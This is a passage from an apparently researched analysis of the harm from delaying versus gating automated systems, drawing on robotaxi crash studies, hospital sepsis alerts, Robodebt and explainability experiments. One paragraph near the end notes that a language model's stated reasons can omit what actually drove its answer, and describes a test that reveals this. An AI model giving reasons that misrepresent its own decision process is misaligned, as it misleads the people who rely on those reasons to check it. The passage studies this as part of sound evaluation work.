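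The result depends on the early cars getting much better. If they stayed only 10 per cent safer, they would prevent about 3,000 deaths a year once they drove 80 per cent of miles, and fewer than 150,000 over fifty years, at the 2016 death toll. Waiting until 2040 for nearly perfect cars would then save far more people. RAND expects the early cars to improve because their software gets better largely through experience on the road, which a bigger fleet gains faster. Kalra and Groves accepted that waiting might do little harm if cars could improve quickly without widespread use, but they thought this implausible.

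#### Do the cars have to be on sale to improve?

Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, has since provided a partial test. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared its robotaxis with human drivers in the same places from 2021 to 2024. The robotaxis drove about 50 million miles with no human driver, while people drove 222 billion, and the robotaxis had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile. So one company came close to the 75 per cent threshold with about 0.02 per cent of the local mileage and without selling any cars. RAND's threshold concerned deaths rather than all crashes, but this is still good evidence against the idea that self-driving cars must be in general use before they become much safer than people.

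Driving on public roads may still have helped. Waymo's crash rate in Phoenix was 66 per cent below the human rate in 2023 and 83 per cent below it in 2024. In San Francisco, it went from 10 to 31 per cent below the human rate. The fleet's mileage rose steeply over the same period. These trends are consistent with learning from road driving, but the 2023 figures come from only 16 crashes, and better sensors or more simulation could have produced the same trends.

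#### Public backlash

RAND's figures also leave out public anger. Kalra acknowledged that a backlash after one crash, even one caused by a fairly safe car, could halt the whole industry and so lead to the most deaths. She thought the right time for release was probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect", which is more cautious than her model's results. RAND discloses that her husband was president of Nuro, a company that develops automated vehicles, and states that he had no influence on the report.

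Two crashes have since provided evidence about this worry. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Teoh and colleagues write that the crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programmes. But the backlash did not stop the industry. Waymo's driverless mileage in San Francisco, where Cruise had mainly operated, reached 13.5 million in 2024. Including the backlash in a model would still make early release look somewhat worse, particularly for a company whose cars drive only slightly better than people.

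### Crash rates of driverless cars

The newest peer-reviewed comparison is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). It compares Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same types of vehicle, on the same types of road and in the same places. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that caused any reported injury, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96 per cent less frequent (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more frequent.

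Waymo supplied the mileage for that study and counts it among its own publications, so the IIHS comparison is a useful check. The main difficulty for both studies is that Waymo has had to report even trivial scrapes, while people fail to report about half of their crashes to the police. To deal with this, Teoh and colleagues read the accounts of 736 crashes involving automated cars from several companies and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22 per cent. Only 64 of the crashes they kept involved a Waymo car with no human driver. The results also varied by city, with 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 3 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

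None of the Waymo crashes that IIHS studied was fatal, but this is very weak evidence about the risk of death, because an average human driver would have had roughly a one in three chance of covering the same distance without a fatal crash. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about one per 45 million miles.

Injury figures also make the cars look safer than they are because an empty car has no occupants to injure. Nobody was inside the Waymo vehicle in 31 of the 64 crashes. Jang (2026) measured this effect among the more severe crashes in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a preprint that covers every driverless operator. Someone was hurt in 66 per cent of the human crashes and 28 per cent of the driverless ones. When the driverless car had someone inside, the figure was 44 per cent, so empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the gap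 between human and driverless crashes.

The average human driver may also be the wrong comparison, since many people might travel in a new car with automatic braking if they couldn't take a robotaxi. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports on an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that tested both comparisons. Injury claims were 92 per cent lower than for drivers in general and 90 per cent lower than for drivers of the newest cars, so the choice of comparison made little difference.

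These results allow a rough estimate of the harm a one-month pause would do today. In its own comparison, which has not been peer reviewed, Waymo claims that over 271.3 million miles to June 2026 its cars had 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, and 841 fewer with any injury, than average drivers would have had over the same distance. The fleet has recently covered about 15 million miles a month. At those rates, a month's pause would lead to about three more serious crashes and 46 more crashes with any injury.

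The true number is probably lower, because the estimate assumes that people would drive all of those miles. Robotaxis travel many miles empty between passengers, which people driving their own cars would not do. Teoh and colleagues warn that the extra traffic could reduce or even reverse the benefit to the population. Even this rough estimate is possible only for Waymo, because no other company publishes its driverless mileage in full. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) adds that current federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

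### TREWS and the randomised trials

In 2022 Adams and colleagues published a prospective study of TREWS, the sepsis alert, at five hospitals already using it. The study included 6,877 patients who met the criteria for sepsis. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) among patients whose alert a clinician had confirmed within three hours. The relative reduction was 18.7 per cent after adjustment for differences between the patients.

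The study was not a randomised trial because clinicians decided for themselves which alerts to confirm and how quickly. A well-staffed ward may answer alerts sooner and also give better care in other ways, so some of the 3.3 points may be due to staffing. But clinicians may also respond faster to the patients who look worst, which would hide part of the benefit. Statistical adjustment can correct for such differences only if they appear in the records.

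The figure also cannot be used directly to calculate the harm from delay, because it compares prompt with late responses to TREWS, whereas a hospital that delays has no TREWS at all. Suppose a hospital treats 100 sepsis patients a month and its clinicians would confirm half of the alerts within three hours. Even if the whole difference is real, each month of delay would lead to between one and two extra deaths rather than three, and fewer if an older alert would have flagged some of the same patients.

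The randomised evidence is better but scarce. The CONCERN trial, which covered 74 hospital units in two health systems and published its results in 2025, is the strongest support for the view that delaying a ward alert can kill people. But the score depends on nurses' own checks, so a hospital where nurses have less time for them might gain less.

An earlier trial, reported in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), tested software that reads heart tracings and warns doctors about patients at high risk of dying. It involved 39 physicians and 15,965 patients and met its primary outcome, a reduction in deaths from any cause. The clearest result of a randomised sepsis trial in Thailand was about treatment rather than survival. According to *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, 68 per cent of patients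 received antibiotics within an hour when staff had a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60 per cent when they did not.

### Unseen victims

Critics of drug regulation have long argued that agencies are too cautious for the same reason that the hospital's managers might be. An agency is blamed if it approves a harmful drug, but not if people die of their disease while it holds back a good one. In 2016 the chief US road safety regulator, Mark Rosekind, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars when he asked how many lives would be lost while the country waited for perfect ones. Bryant Walker Smith, who wrote the book chapter *Regulation and the Risk of Inaction*, said on Robohub that he was "concerned about computer drivers" but "terrified about human drivers."

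A randomised trial can help estimate how many people die because of waiting. If about half of the 60,000 admissions in the CONCERN trial were to units without the score, about 120 fewer patients would have died in those units at the death rate of the units that had it.

Delaying a product harms people only if the product works, and many products don't. Epic's sepsis model was already in wide use when researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. It caught 33 per cent of sepsis cases, and only 12 per cent of its alerts were correct. Delaying it for a year would have done patients very little harm. Most developers also don't find out whether their product helps anyone. Only three of the 11 studies in the review of sepsis alerts measured what happened to patients in practice.

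A fair estimate must therefore include the chance that the product works. If one ward alert system in three performs like CONCERN and the other two achieve nothing, the expected number of lives lost by the hospital's wait falls from 24 to eight, before counting any harm a bad alert might do. The hospital should use its own estimate of the odds, which should be higher for a vendor with good trial results than for one with none.

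The contrast between the visible victims of a bad release and the unseen victims of delay also fits cars better than ward alerts. When a robotaxi hits someone, its involvement is obvious, but staff may never connect a patient's death to an alert that failed to go off, so the victims of a bad release can be as hard to see as the victims of delay.

### May a machine face a stricter standard than a person?

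A rule that self-driving cars must be 75 or 90 per cent safer than people holds them to a standard that few human drivers could meet. Philosophers have mostly discussed such double standards for transparency, with some wanting equal standards for people and machines and others wanting a higher one for machines. In *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans*, Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) argue that it is sometimes acceptable for a machine to be less accurate than the human it replaces.

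One reason Mainz and colleagues give is speed. In their example, doctors assess 100 patients for sepsis and judge 90 correctly. Five patients die because the doctors miss their sepsis, and ten more die because the diagnosis comes too late. Software judges only 80 correctly and misses ten cases, but it finds the other cases early enough to save all of those patients, so at most ten patients die instead of 15. The argument works only if late decisions do severe harm and unnecessary treatment does little. Mainz and colleagues say that antibiotics and intravenous fluids are very safe for individual patients. This slightly overstates their safety, because some people are allergic to antibiotics and fluids can harm people with heart failure.

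Their other reason is cost, since a cheaper system frees money for other patients, though they accept that this depends on how the hospital spends it. Many people would think it wrong to miss a few more stomach cancers to treat a large number of broken ankles slightly better.

The answer also depends on which human is used as the standard. Mainz and colleagues choose the best person who is reasonably available, which on a hospital ward at 3 a.m. means the nurse on duty rather than a professor of intensive care. For cars, the usual standard is the average driver, and that average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive people. Teoh and colleagues say that beating it does not make a car "safe". Streetsblog NYC makes the same complaint in the title of *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026). A sober and attentive driver may already be more than 10 per cent safer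 than average, so a car that only just passes the lenient test could put her at greater risk while reducing deaths overall.

Another good reason for a stricter standard is that a small advantage is hard to confirm. RAND noted in 2017 that there was no accepted method for telling whether a car was safer than a human driver. At the human rate in the IIHS data, distinguishing a 10 per cent reduction in fatal crashes from chance would take more than 15 billion miles, or over 80 years for Waymo's fleet at its recent pace. A 75 per cent reduction would become clear within a few hundred million miles. Regulators could get an answer sooner by counting all police-reportable crashes, since even a 10 per cent difference in those would show after roughly 85 million miles. But they would then have to assume that deaths fall at the same rate as crashes overall.

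## Estimating the harm done by hidden errors

A faulty alert can kill patients too, and managers can estimate that harm before release in much the same way:

expected harm = chance of a hidden fault × harm per month while it operates × detection time

Detection time runs from when a fault first causes harm until someone finds and fixes it. Suppose a group of hospitals is considering an alert with a one in ten chance of a hidden fault, and a faulty version would lead to 20 extra deaths a month. If staff find and fix the fault within a year, the expected harm is 24 deaths (0.1 × 20 × 12). If they take five years, it is 120.

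Detection time is the hardest of the three to predict. A fault that rarely changes a result can last for years, as happened with the IELTS English test. According to Báo Gia Lai's *Cambridge English chính thức bị phạt 875.000 bảng Anh* (2026), two faults in its marking software affected 93,865 of 7.8 million tests (about 1.2 per cent) between August 2023 and September 2025, and gave 62,794 candidates the wrong score. The software was not a black box, since it only compared answers with a fixed key, but a candidate with a disappointing score would probably have blamed her own English.

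Faults also last longer if the people they harm don't complain. The American insurer UnitedHealth faces a lawsuit over nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how many days of rehabilitation a patient needs. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, the plaintiffs allege that about 90 per cent of appeals against its denials succeeded but only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. On those figures, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, which are easy to overlook. (The error rate for all denials may be well below 90 per cent, because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal.)

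Even a large number of complaints may not show what caused the errors. KSL's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims* reports that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) counted 66,000 errors in collecting evidence for claims in 2021 and 329,000 in 2026. The VA expanded an automated tool over the same period but denies that the tool causes errors, and the totals alone cannot show whether it does.

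### One fault at many sites

If two doctors each miss one case in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same case only once in a hundred. Two copies of the same program will miss the same tenth of cases, so a second opinion from another hospital adds little if both hospitals run the same software. Comparing hospitals may not reveal the error either, since none will stand out if all make the same mistake.

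The VA's automated decisions on benefits for veterans' survivors are an extreme example. WHQR's *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (2026) reports that auditors found errors in 8,000 of 8,100 decisions, largely because of flawed preset rules. In one case, the software approved a claim because the veteran had suffered from hypertension, although the death certificate listed pulmonary hypertension, a different disease. Most of the errors were less serious than the total suggests. About 98 per cent of the award letters left out legally required findings or summaries of evidence. Wrongful approvals cost at least $2.7 million.

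People can share an error too. Military Times' *Errors in disability cases for ‘painful scars’ resulted in overpayment* (2026) reports that auditors estimated VA staff had made at least one mistake in 38 per cent of 47,300 decisions about painful scars. One cause was a form that did not clearly distinguish objective from subjective evidence. The VA disputes how the auditors presented this estimate, and points out that only seven of the 60 errors they actually found led to improper payments. Still, most of the decisions were free of error even though everyone used the same form. Staff presumably read it in different ways, whereas a program applies a bad rule the same way every time.

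Identical software also has an advantage, because one correction can repair every copy. This only helps if somebody finds the fault and every site installs the correction.

### An algorithm that treated cost as need

Many American health systems use software to choose which patients with complex illnesses get extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients whose risk scores were in the top 3 per cent. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same help.

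The algorithm went wrong because its designers trained it to predict each patient's health care costs and treated high cost as a sign of high need. Americans with equal needs do not have equal access to care, so less is spent on a Black patient than on an equally sick white one. Healthcare Dive puts the difference at $1,801 a year. That figure must compare patients in similar health, because the Black patients in the study cost more on average ($8,442 against $7,540). Average spending hid the problem because the Black patients were also sicker, with 1.9 chronic illnesses each compared with 1.2 for white patients, and should have cost more still.

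The study appeared in October 2019, almost four years after the period these records cover. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the bias because they had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health records, a combination that outside researchers rarely obtain.

Documentation that named future cost as the target would have given a careful reader a clue. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes the right question, whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. But the designers already knew the target and saw nothing wrong with it. Obermeyer told Scientific American that cost efficiently summarizes a person's needs and is available in many datasets without cleaning.

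An explanation that correctly attributed a patient's low score to his few past insurance claims might have made things worse by leading his doctor to conclude that he was healthy. Outcome testing would have found the fault soonest, but only if the testers had compared scores with illness rather than with cost, which the algorithm predicted well, and had done so separately for each race.

Correcting the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. PBS reports that the researchers reduced the bias by 84 per cent when they retrained the algorithm on data about patients' health. Tools of this type score about 200 million Americans a year, according to industry estimates. The study covers only one algorithm at one hospital, so applying its result to all of them would be a guess.

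### The Epic sepsis model

The target was also part of the problem in Epic's sepsis model, which missed two-thirds of cases in the test on 38,455 hospital stays. Karandeep Singh, who worked on that test, gives two reasons in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It also dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model was built to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised.

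Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the consequences in 77,582 hospital stays. The model had an AUROC of 0.87 when they counted every prediction up to discharge, but 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they also excluded predictions made after staff had ordered any relevant test or treatment. The model used antibiotics as an input, so part of its apparent ability to predict sepsis came from the doctors' own orders.

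Epic did provide documentation, but it was misleading. Its information sheet gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, while the model scored 0.63 in the Michigan test. Singh criticized Epic for using a definition of sepsis that was not clinically meaningful, but did not accuse it of a faulty analysis. Requiring a performance sheet would therefore not have stopped the model, and might have made buyers more confident in it. If the sheet had stated how Epic dated the onset of sepsis, an expert could have noticed the problem.

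Explanations might also have helped. If the alerts had repeatedly listed antibiotics among their reasons, a nurse could have noticed that the software was repeating what the doctor already suspected. Experiments would need to test whether staff notice such things in practice.

An early outcome test nearly revealed the fault. Bennett, Russell and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*, tested the model on 8,206 stays at five Colorado hospitals. It outperformed the hospitals' existing score, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.62. But it typically reached the alert threshold seven hours after the patient's first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. The paper, co-written by an Epic employee, mentions this delay but concludes that the model was moderately accurate. Bennett and colleagues, like Epic, used billing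 codes to decide who had sepsis.

The better-known validation, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), appeared in June 2021, about three years after Epic released the model. Epic released a new version in 2022, but *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) notes that more than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025. By then, detection time may have reached seven years for some of their patients, although the fault had been public for the last four.

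The same fault had different effects at different hospitals. At the four health systems in the 2026 study, the old model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new one's from 0.82 to 0.92. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the old model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A good result at one hospital was therefore weak evidence that the model would do well at another.

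The monthly harm is much harder to estimate than the duration. NHLBI, the US government's heart and lung institute, reports that the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 cases in the 2021 test. Doctors may have recognised many of these cases without the model, so 1,709 is not the number of people it harmed. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians had missed. Hospitals would have to weigh that benefit against the harm from false alarms and false reassurance. None of these studies measured whether the model raised or lowered the number of deaths.

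### Robodebt and the cancelled payments

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, used an easily understood calculation. It compared the income people had reported each fortnight with the annual income on their tax records, as The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* explains, and issued debt notices without human oversight. To make the comparison, it spread the annual figure evenly over the year.

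Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in six months of full-time work, then claims benefits for the other six months while earning nothing. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden that amount in each fortnight when she claimed. An expert witness to the royal commission on the scheme points out in The Conversation that students were especially likely to have uneven earnings because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

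The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. That averages about A$33 million a month. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how tribunal members struck down the use of averaging in numerous cases during those years, but the scheme continued. Officials also ignored advice that it might be illegal. The Federal Court ruled it illegal only in 2019, and The New Daily (2023) reports a later settlement of A$1.2 billion.

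A welfare lawyer could have spotted the fault from a public description of the method. A notice showing the division by 26 would have helped some claimants dispute their debts, though others could not respond because of disability or distress. Outcome testing would also have been quick, since officials could have compared a few hundred debts with people's payslips. But much of the detection time passed after people had found the fault. More transparency would have shortened that period only by putting pressure on officials who could have stopped the scheme.

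The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes a similar problem in Australia soon afterwards. In April 2022 a change in the law gave officials discretion over whether to cut off a job seeker who had failed to meet the conditions for a payment. Nobody changed the software, which kept cancelling payments automatically. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports that the error was discovered in September 2023, when outside lawyers were advising the employment department on something else. The department took almost ten more months to pause the cancellations, although it had draft advice about the legal risk by March 2024, according to InnovationAus.

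The charity Brotherhood of St. Laurence notes in *Urgent employment services reform needed to address compliance failings* (2025) that at least 964 people had their payments unlawfully cancelled before the pause and another 45 after it. If the cancellations came at a steady rate, more than a third of the 964 happened after the lawyers raised the problem.

Ordinary accuracy tests would have missed this fault because the software did what its designers had intended. A true explanation, such as "you missed an appointment without a reasonable excuse", would not have shown the job seeker that an official should have made a further decision. Documentation would have worked best here. With a list linking each rule in the software to a section of the law, the department would have known which rule to rewrite when that section changed.

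### When a gate prevents more harm than it causes

We can now compare the harm from hidden errors with the harm from waiting. Let p be the chance that a system has a hidden fault, q the chance that the gate catches it, h the monthly harm from a faulty system, and T the time it would take to detect the fault without the gate. Let b be the monthly benefit of a sound system and D the delay in months.

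If the system is faulty and the gate catches the fault, the hospitals avoid harm of h × T. The chance of this is p × q. If the system is sound, the wait costs b × D, and the chance of this is 1 − p. If the system is faulty and the gate misses the fault, the wait merely postpones the harm. The gate is therefore worthwhile when

p × q × h × T > (1 − p) × b × D

Suppose the hospital group has a gate that takes six months and catches half of all faults (q = 0.5), and that a sound alert would prevent 10 deaths a month. As before, the chance of a fault is one in ten, and a faulty alert causes 20 deaths a month.

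| Assumption | Expected deaths the gate prevents | Expected deaths from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection takes 12 months | 12 | 54 | Release |
| Detection takes 60 months | 60 | 54 | Gate |
| Detection takes 12 months, but the gate catches every fault | 24 | 54 | Release |
| Detection takes 12 months, but the gate takes only one month | 12 | 9 | Gate |

With these figures, the two sides are equal if the fault takes 54 months to detect. Making the gate quicker can matter more than making it more thorough, since even a perfect gate is not worth a six-month wait if staff would find the fault within a year.

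The rule assumes that every system without a fault is beneficial. Suppose instead that 10 per cent of alerts are harmful, 60 per cent are useless and 30 per cent work. The expected deaths from waiting then fall from 54 to 18 (0.3 × 10 × 6), and the gate becomes worthwhile once detection takes more than 18 months.

The faults in the IELTS software, the two Australian systems, the care-management algorithm and Epic's model all lasted longer than 18 months, though few clearly lasted longer than 54 months. These cases are not a fair sample, because faults that staff fix within a week rarely make the news and nobody can list those still undiscovered.

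The value of q depends on what the gate requires. For Epic's model, requiring a performance sheet would have had almost no chance of catching the fault, while requiring test results from before treatment began would have had a good chance. The number of hospitals does not change the answer by itself, because doubling it doubles both the harm from a faulty alert and the benefit of a sound one. But a good test is better value with more hospitals, because they can share the cost.

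#### Harms that the rule leaves out

A total of deaths or dollars doesn't show who bears the harm. An algorithm might help white patients so much that the rule favours immediate release, even though it leaves Black patients worse off. A hospital can do the calculation separately for each group, but it must still decide whether a gain for one justifies a loss for another.

The rule also assumes that harm stops when someone corrects the fault. Robodebt's victims received a settlement, but it could not undo the years they had spent fearing debt collectors. Such lasting harm favours a gate most strongly when the harm from waiting is easier to repair, as when a welfare office keeps its slower manual procedure for a few more months. It does not settle the choice for a ward alert, because deaths during the wait are also irreversible.

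Loss of trust is even harder to quantify. The Brotherhood of St. Laurence called the Ombudsman's report "the point of no return for public confidence" in Australia's employment services. England's exam regulator fined Cambridge English, a co-owner of IELTS, £875,000 partly because the marking faults had damaged trust in the test, even though the company had already spent more than £6 million on remedies and improvements. If nurses ignore a reliable alert because the previous one was useless, the old fault still harms patients after the hospital has replaced the software. But a hospital could also lose its patients' trust by waiting, if their families learned it had left a working alert switched off.

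## Whether explanations help people catch a system's errors

The hospital's vendor will spend part of the six-month wait on a tool that shows which readings raised a patient's score. By the rule for judging gates, the tool is worth waiting for only if it raises q, the chance of catching a hidden fault. It would raise q if people who see a system's reasons notice the bad ones. Readable rules once exposed a dangerous fault in a medical model. But in two large sets of randomised experiments, people who could see how a model worked, or which parts of the input it relied on, accepted its mistakes about as often as people who could not, and sometimes more often.

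### Why a model rated asthma patients as safe

In the mid-1990s, researchers from several institutions trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could read. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the researchers decided not to use the networks on patients. Another method in the project produced readable if-then rules, and one of them gave patients with asthma a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

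The rule matched the records. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthma patients the care that was keeping them alive.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the fault, because the test patients came from the same records. Those with asthma had survived more often, so a model gained accuracy by rating them as low-risk. A clinical trial might have exposed the fault, but perhaps only after some patients with asthma had died at home.

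The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, since they were trained on similar data. They knew ways to repair it, such as retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they were worried because they could not tell what else needed repair. If pregnant women had also received unusually aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have recommended sending them home too. The researchers instead chose logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each fact about the patient. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

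The readable rules revealed a fault in the data, and therefore a probable fault in the neural networks, without explaining either network. The developers who noticed it had time to go through the rules before any patient depended on them.

Asthma was also an easy case, because any doctor knows that it makes pneumonia more dangerous. When Caruana and colleagues trained a newer readable model on 9,847 of the patients, it also predicted a lower risk for people with a history of chest pain or chronic lung disease. They suspected these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care, but said someone would have to investigate before removing the patterns. Whether such a pattern is a fault also depends on what the model is used for. In his slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana says the unrepaired model is good for health insurance but needs repair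 before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

### Whether readable models are less accurate

Choosing logistic regression seemed at the time to mean giving up accuracy. On one of the project's two datasets, it had an AUROC of 0.77, against 0.86 for the neural network. Rudin argues that such sacrifices are often unnecessary and that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models from the start. Her claim is mainly about structured data, meaning records of meaningful facts such as age or blood pressure. On these, she says, complex methods often do no better than simple ones.

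She also thinks that readable models can make the final system more accurate. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the records included cable accounts from the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. But because the team could interpret the results, it found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were generated. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

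The newer pneumonia model supports her. It calculates risk as follows:

risk score = starting value + an amount for each fact + an amount for each of a few pairs of facts

A graph shows how the amount changes with each fact, such as age, and a coloured grid shows how it changes with each pair of facts. Caruana and colleagues compared this model with both simpler models and more opaque ones on two tasks.

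| Model | Can a person read it? | AUROC, death from pneumonia | AUROC, return to hospital within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Graphs for single facts | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Graphs for single facts and pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (many small models combined) | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

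The best readable model came first on one task and practically tied for first on the other. But the pneumonia dataset used here was the one on which the old neural network had led logistic regression by only about 0.02, so the table does not show whether graphs would have closed the much wider gap on the other dataset. Calling these models "readable" is also generous, since the pneumonia model has 56 graphs and grids, the readmission data contain thousands of facts per patient, and Rudin notes that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. A doctor can inspect one graph at a time, as with asthma, without understanding how the whole model will assess a particular patient.

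Rudin's case is harder to make for images. Babic, Gerke and colleagues criticise explanation requirements in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), but agree that simple models can be good enough for structured data. They expect such models to be less accurate in tasks such as image recognition and genetic analysis, where each case consists of a huge number of values with little meaning on their own. Rudin replies that developers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, though she admits that interpretability is much harder to define for images.

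*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews 34 publications, finds no consensus, and makes a more general argument against her. Explainable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best explainable model cannot outperform the best model overall. Requiring explainability can therefore never improve performance and may reduce it. The mathematics is correct, but developers don't search every possible model. They stop at one that does well on the data they have, and that data may be misleading. Correcting the asthma weight would probably have reduced the model's measured accuracy slightly but made the hospital's decisions safer.

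Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, think the dispute can be settled case by case. They argue that once developers specify where and for what purpose they will use a model, either one model is both accurate and interpretable enough, or one of the options is clearly better. That seems right for many uses, but somebody has to make the comparison. Rudin proposes two rules that would force it. The stricter rule would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model existed. The milder rule would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task, and a buyer could ask for that report today.

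### How a post-hoc explanation works

The vendor is offering the hospital a black box, not an interpretable model. Its explanation tool will probably use feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to an output. One common method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of a patient's record, runs the black box on each copy and records how the predicted risk changes. It then fits a simple formula to these results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original record, and presents the inputs with the largest coefficients as the reasons for the prediction.

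An invented alert shows how this can mislead. Its hidden rule gives a risk of 80 per cent when a patient's pulse is above 110 and oxygen saturation is below 92 per cent, and 10 per cent otherwise. A man has a pulse of 116 and a saturation of 91. If the explanation tool varies his pulse by up to five beats and his saturation by up to two points, his pulse never falls to 110, so only the changes in oxygen affect the prediction. The tool will list oxygen as the sole reason, even though the alert would not have fired if his pulse had been 105. A woman with the same saturation and a pulse of 114 gets the same risk score, but some of the variations lower her pulse to 110 or below, so the tool will list both pulse and oxygen.

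Babic and colleagues call this a lack of robustness, and think a doctor who noticed it would naturally question the device. They worry more about doctors who don't notice. A plausible reason gives users what Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they know how the system works, and users may combine it with their existing beliefs to form a convincing but wrong story. Babic and colleagues would rather regulators demanded clinical trials, at least for riskier devices, and they also suggest letting users change the inputs themselves. A nurse who lowered the man's pulse to 105 and watched the alert disappear would learn what the explanation had left out.

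Attributions can still be useful despite this criticism. If the tool lists oxygen, the nurse can check whether the sensor has slipped off the man's finger, even though pulse is missing from the list.

Language models raise a similar problem when they write out reasons for an answer. The reasons are also model output, and they may omit what determined the answer. A tester can check for this by changing one fact in the question. If the answer changes but the stated reasons never mention that fact, a person who relies on them to check the answer won't see that the fact affected it.

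### Pricing flats with a visible model

Post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so people might do better if they can see the model itself. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats using a simple formula based on either two or eight facts about each flat. Some saw the formula, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same flats and predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

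The first experiment ended with two odd flats for which the formula's price was much too high. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the two extra bathrooms raised its predicted price by $700,000. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who could not. On the other flat, which had two bathrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the prediction, but those who could see the formula estimated the actual price less accurately. People who had no model at all did best on that flat.

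People who saw the two-fact formula were much better at guessing what it would predict, but they followed it no more closely on ordinary flats, where its predictions were on average better than their own. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave nearly the same results.

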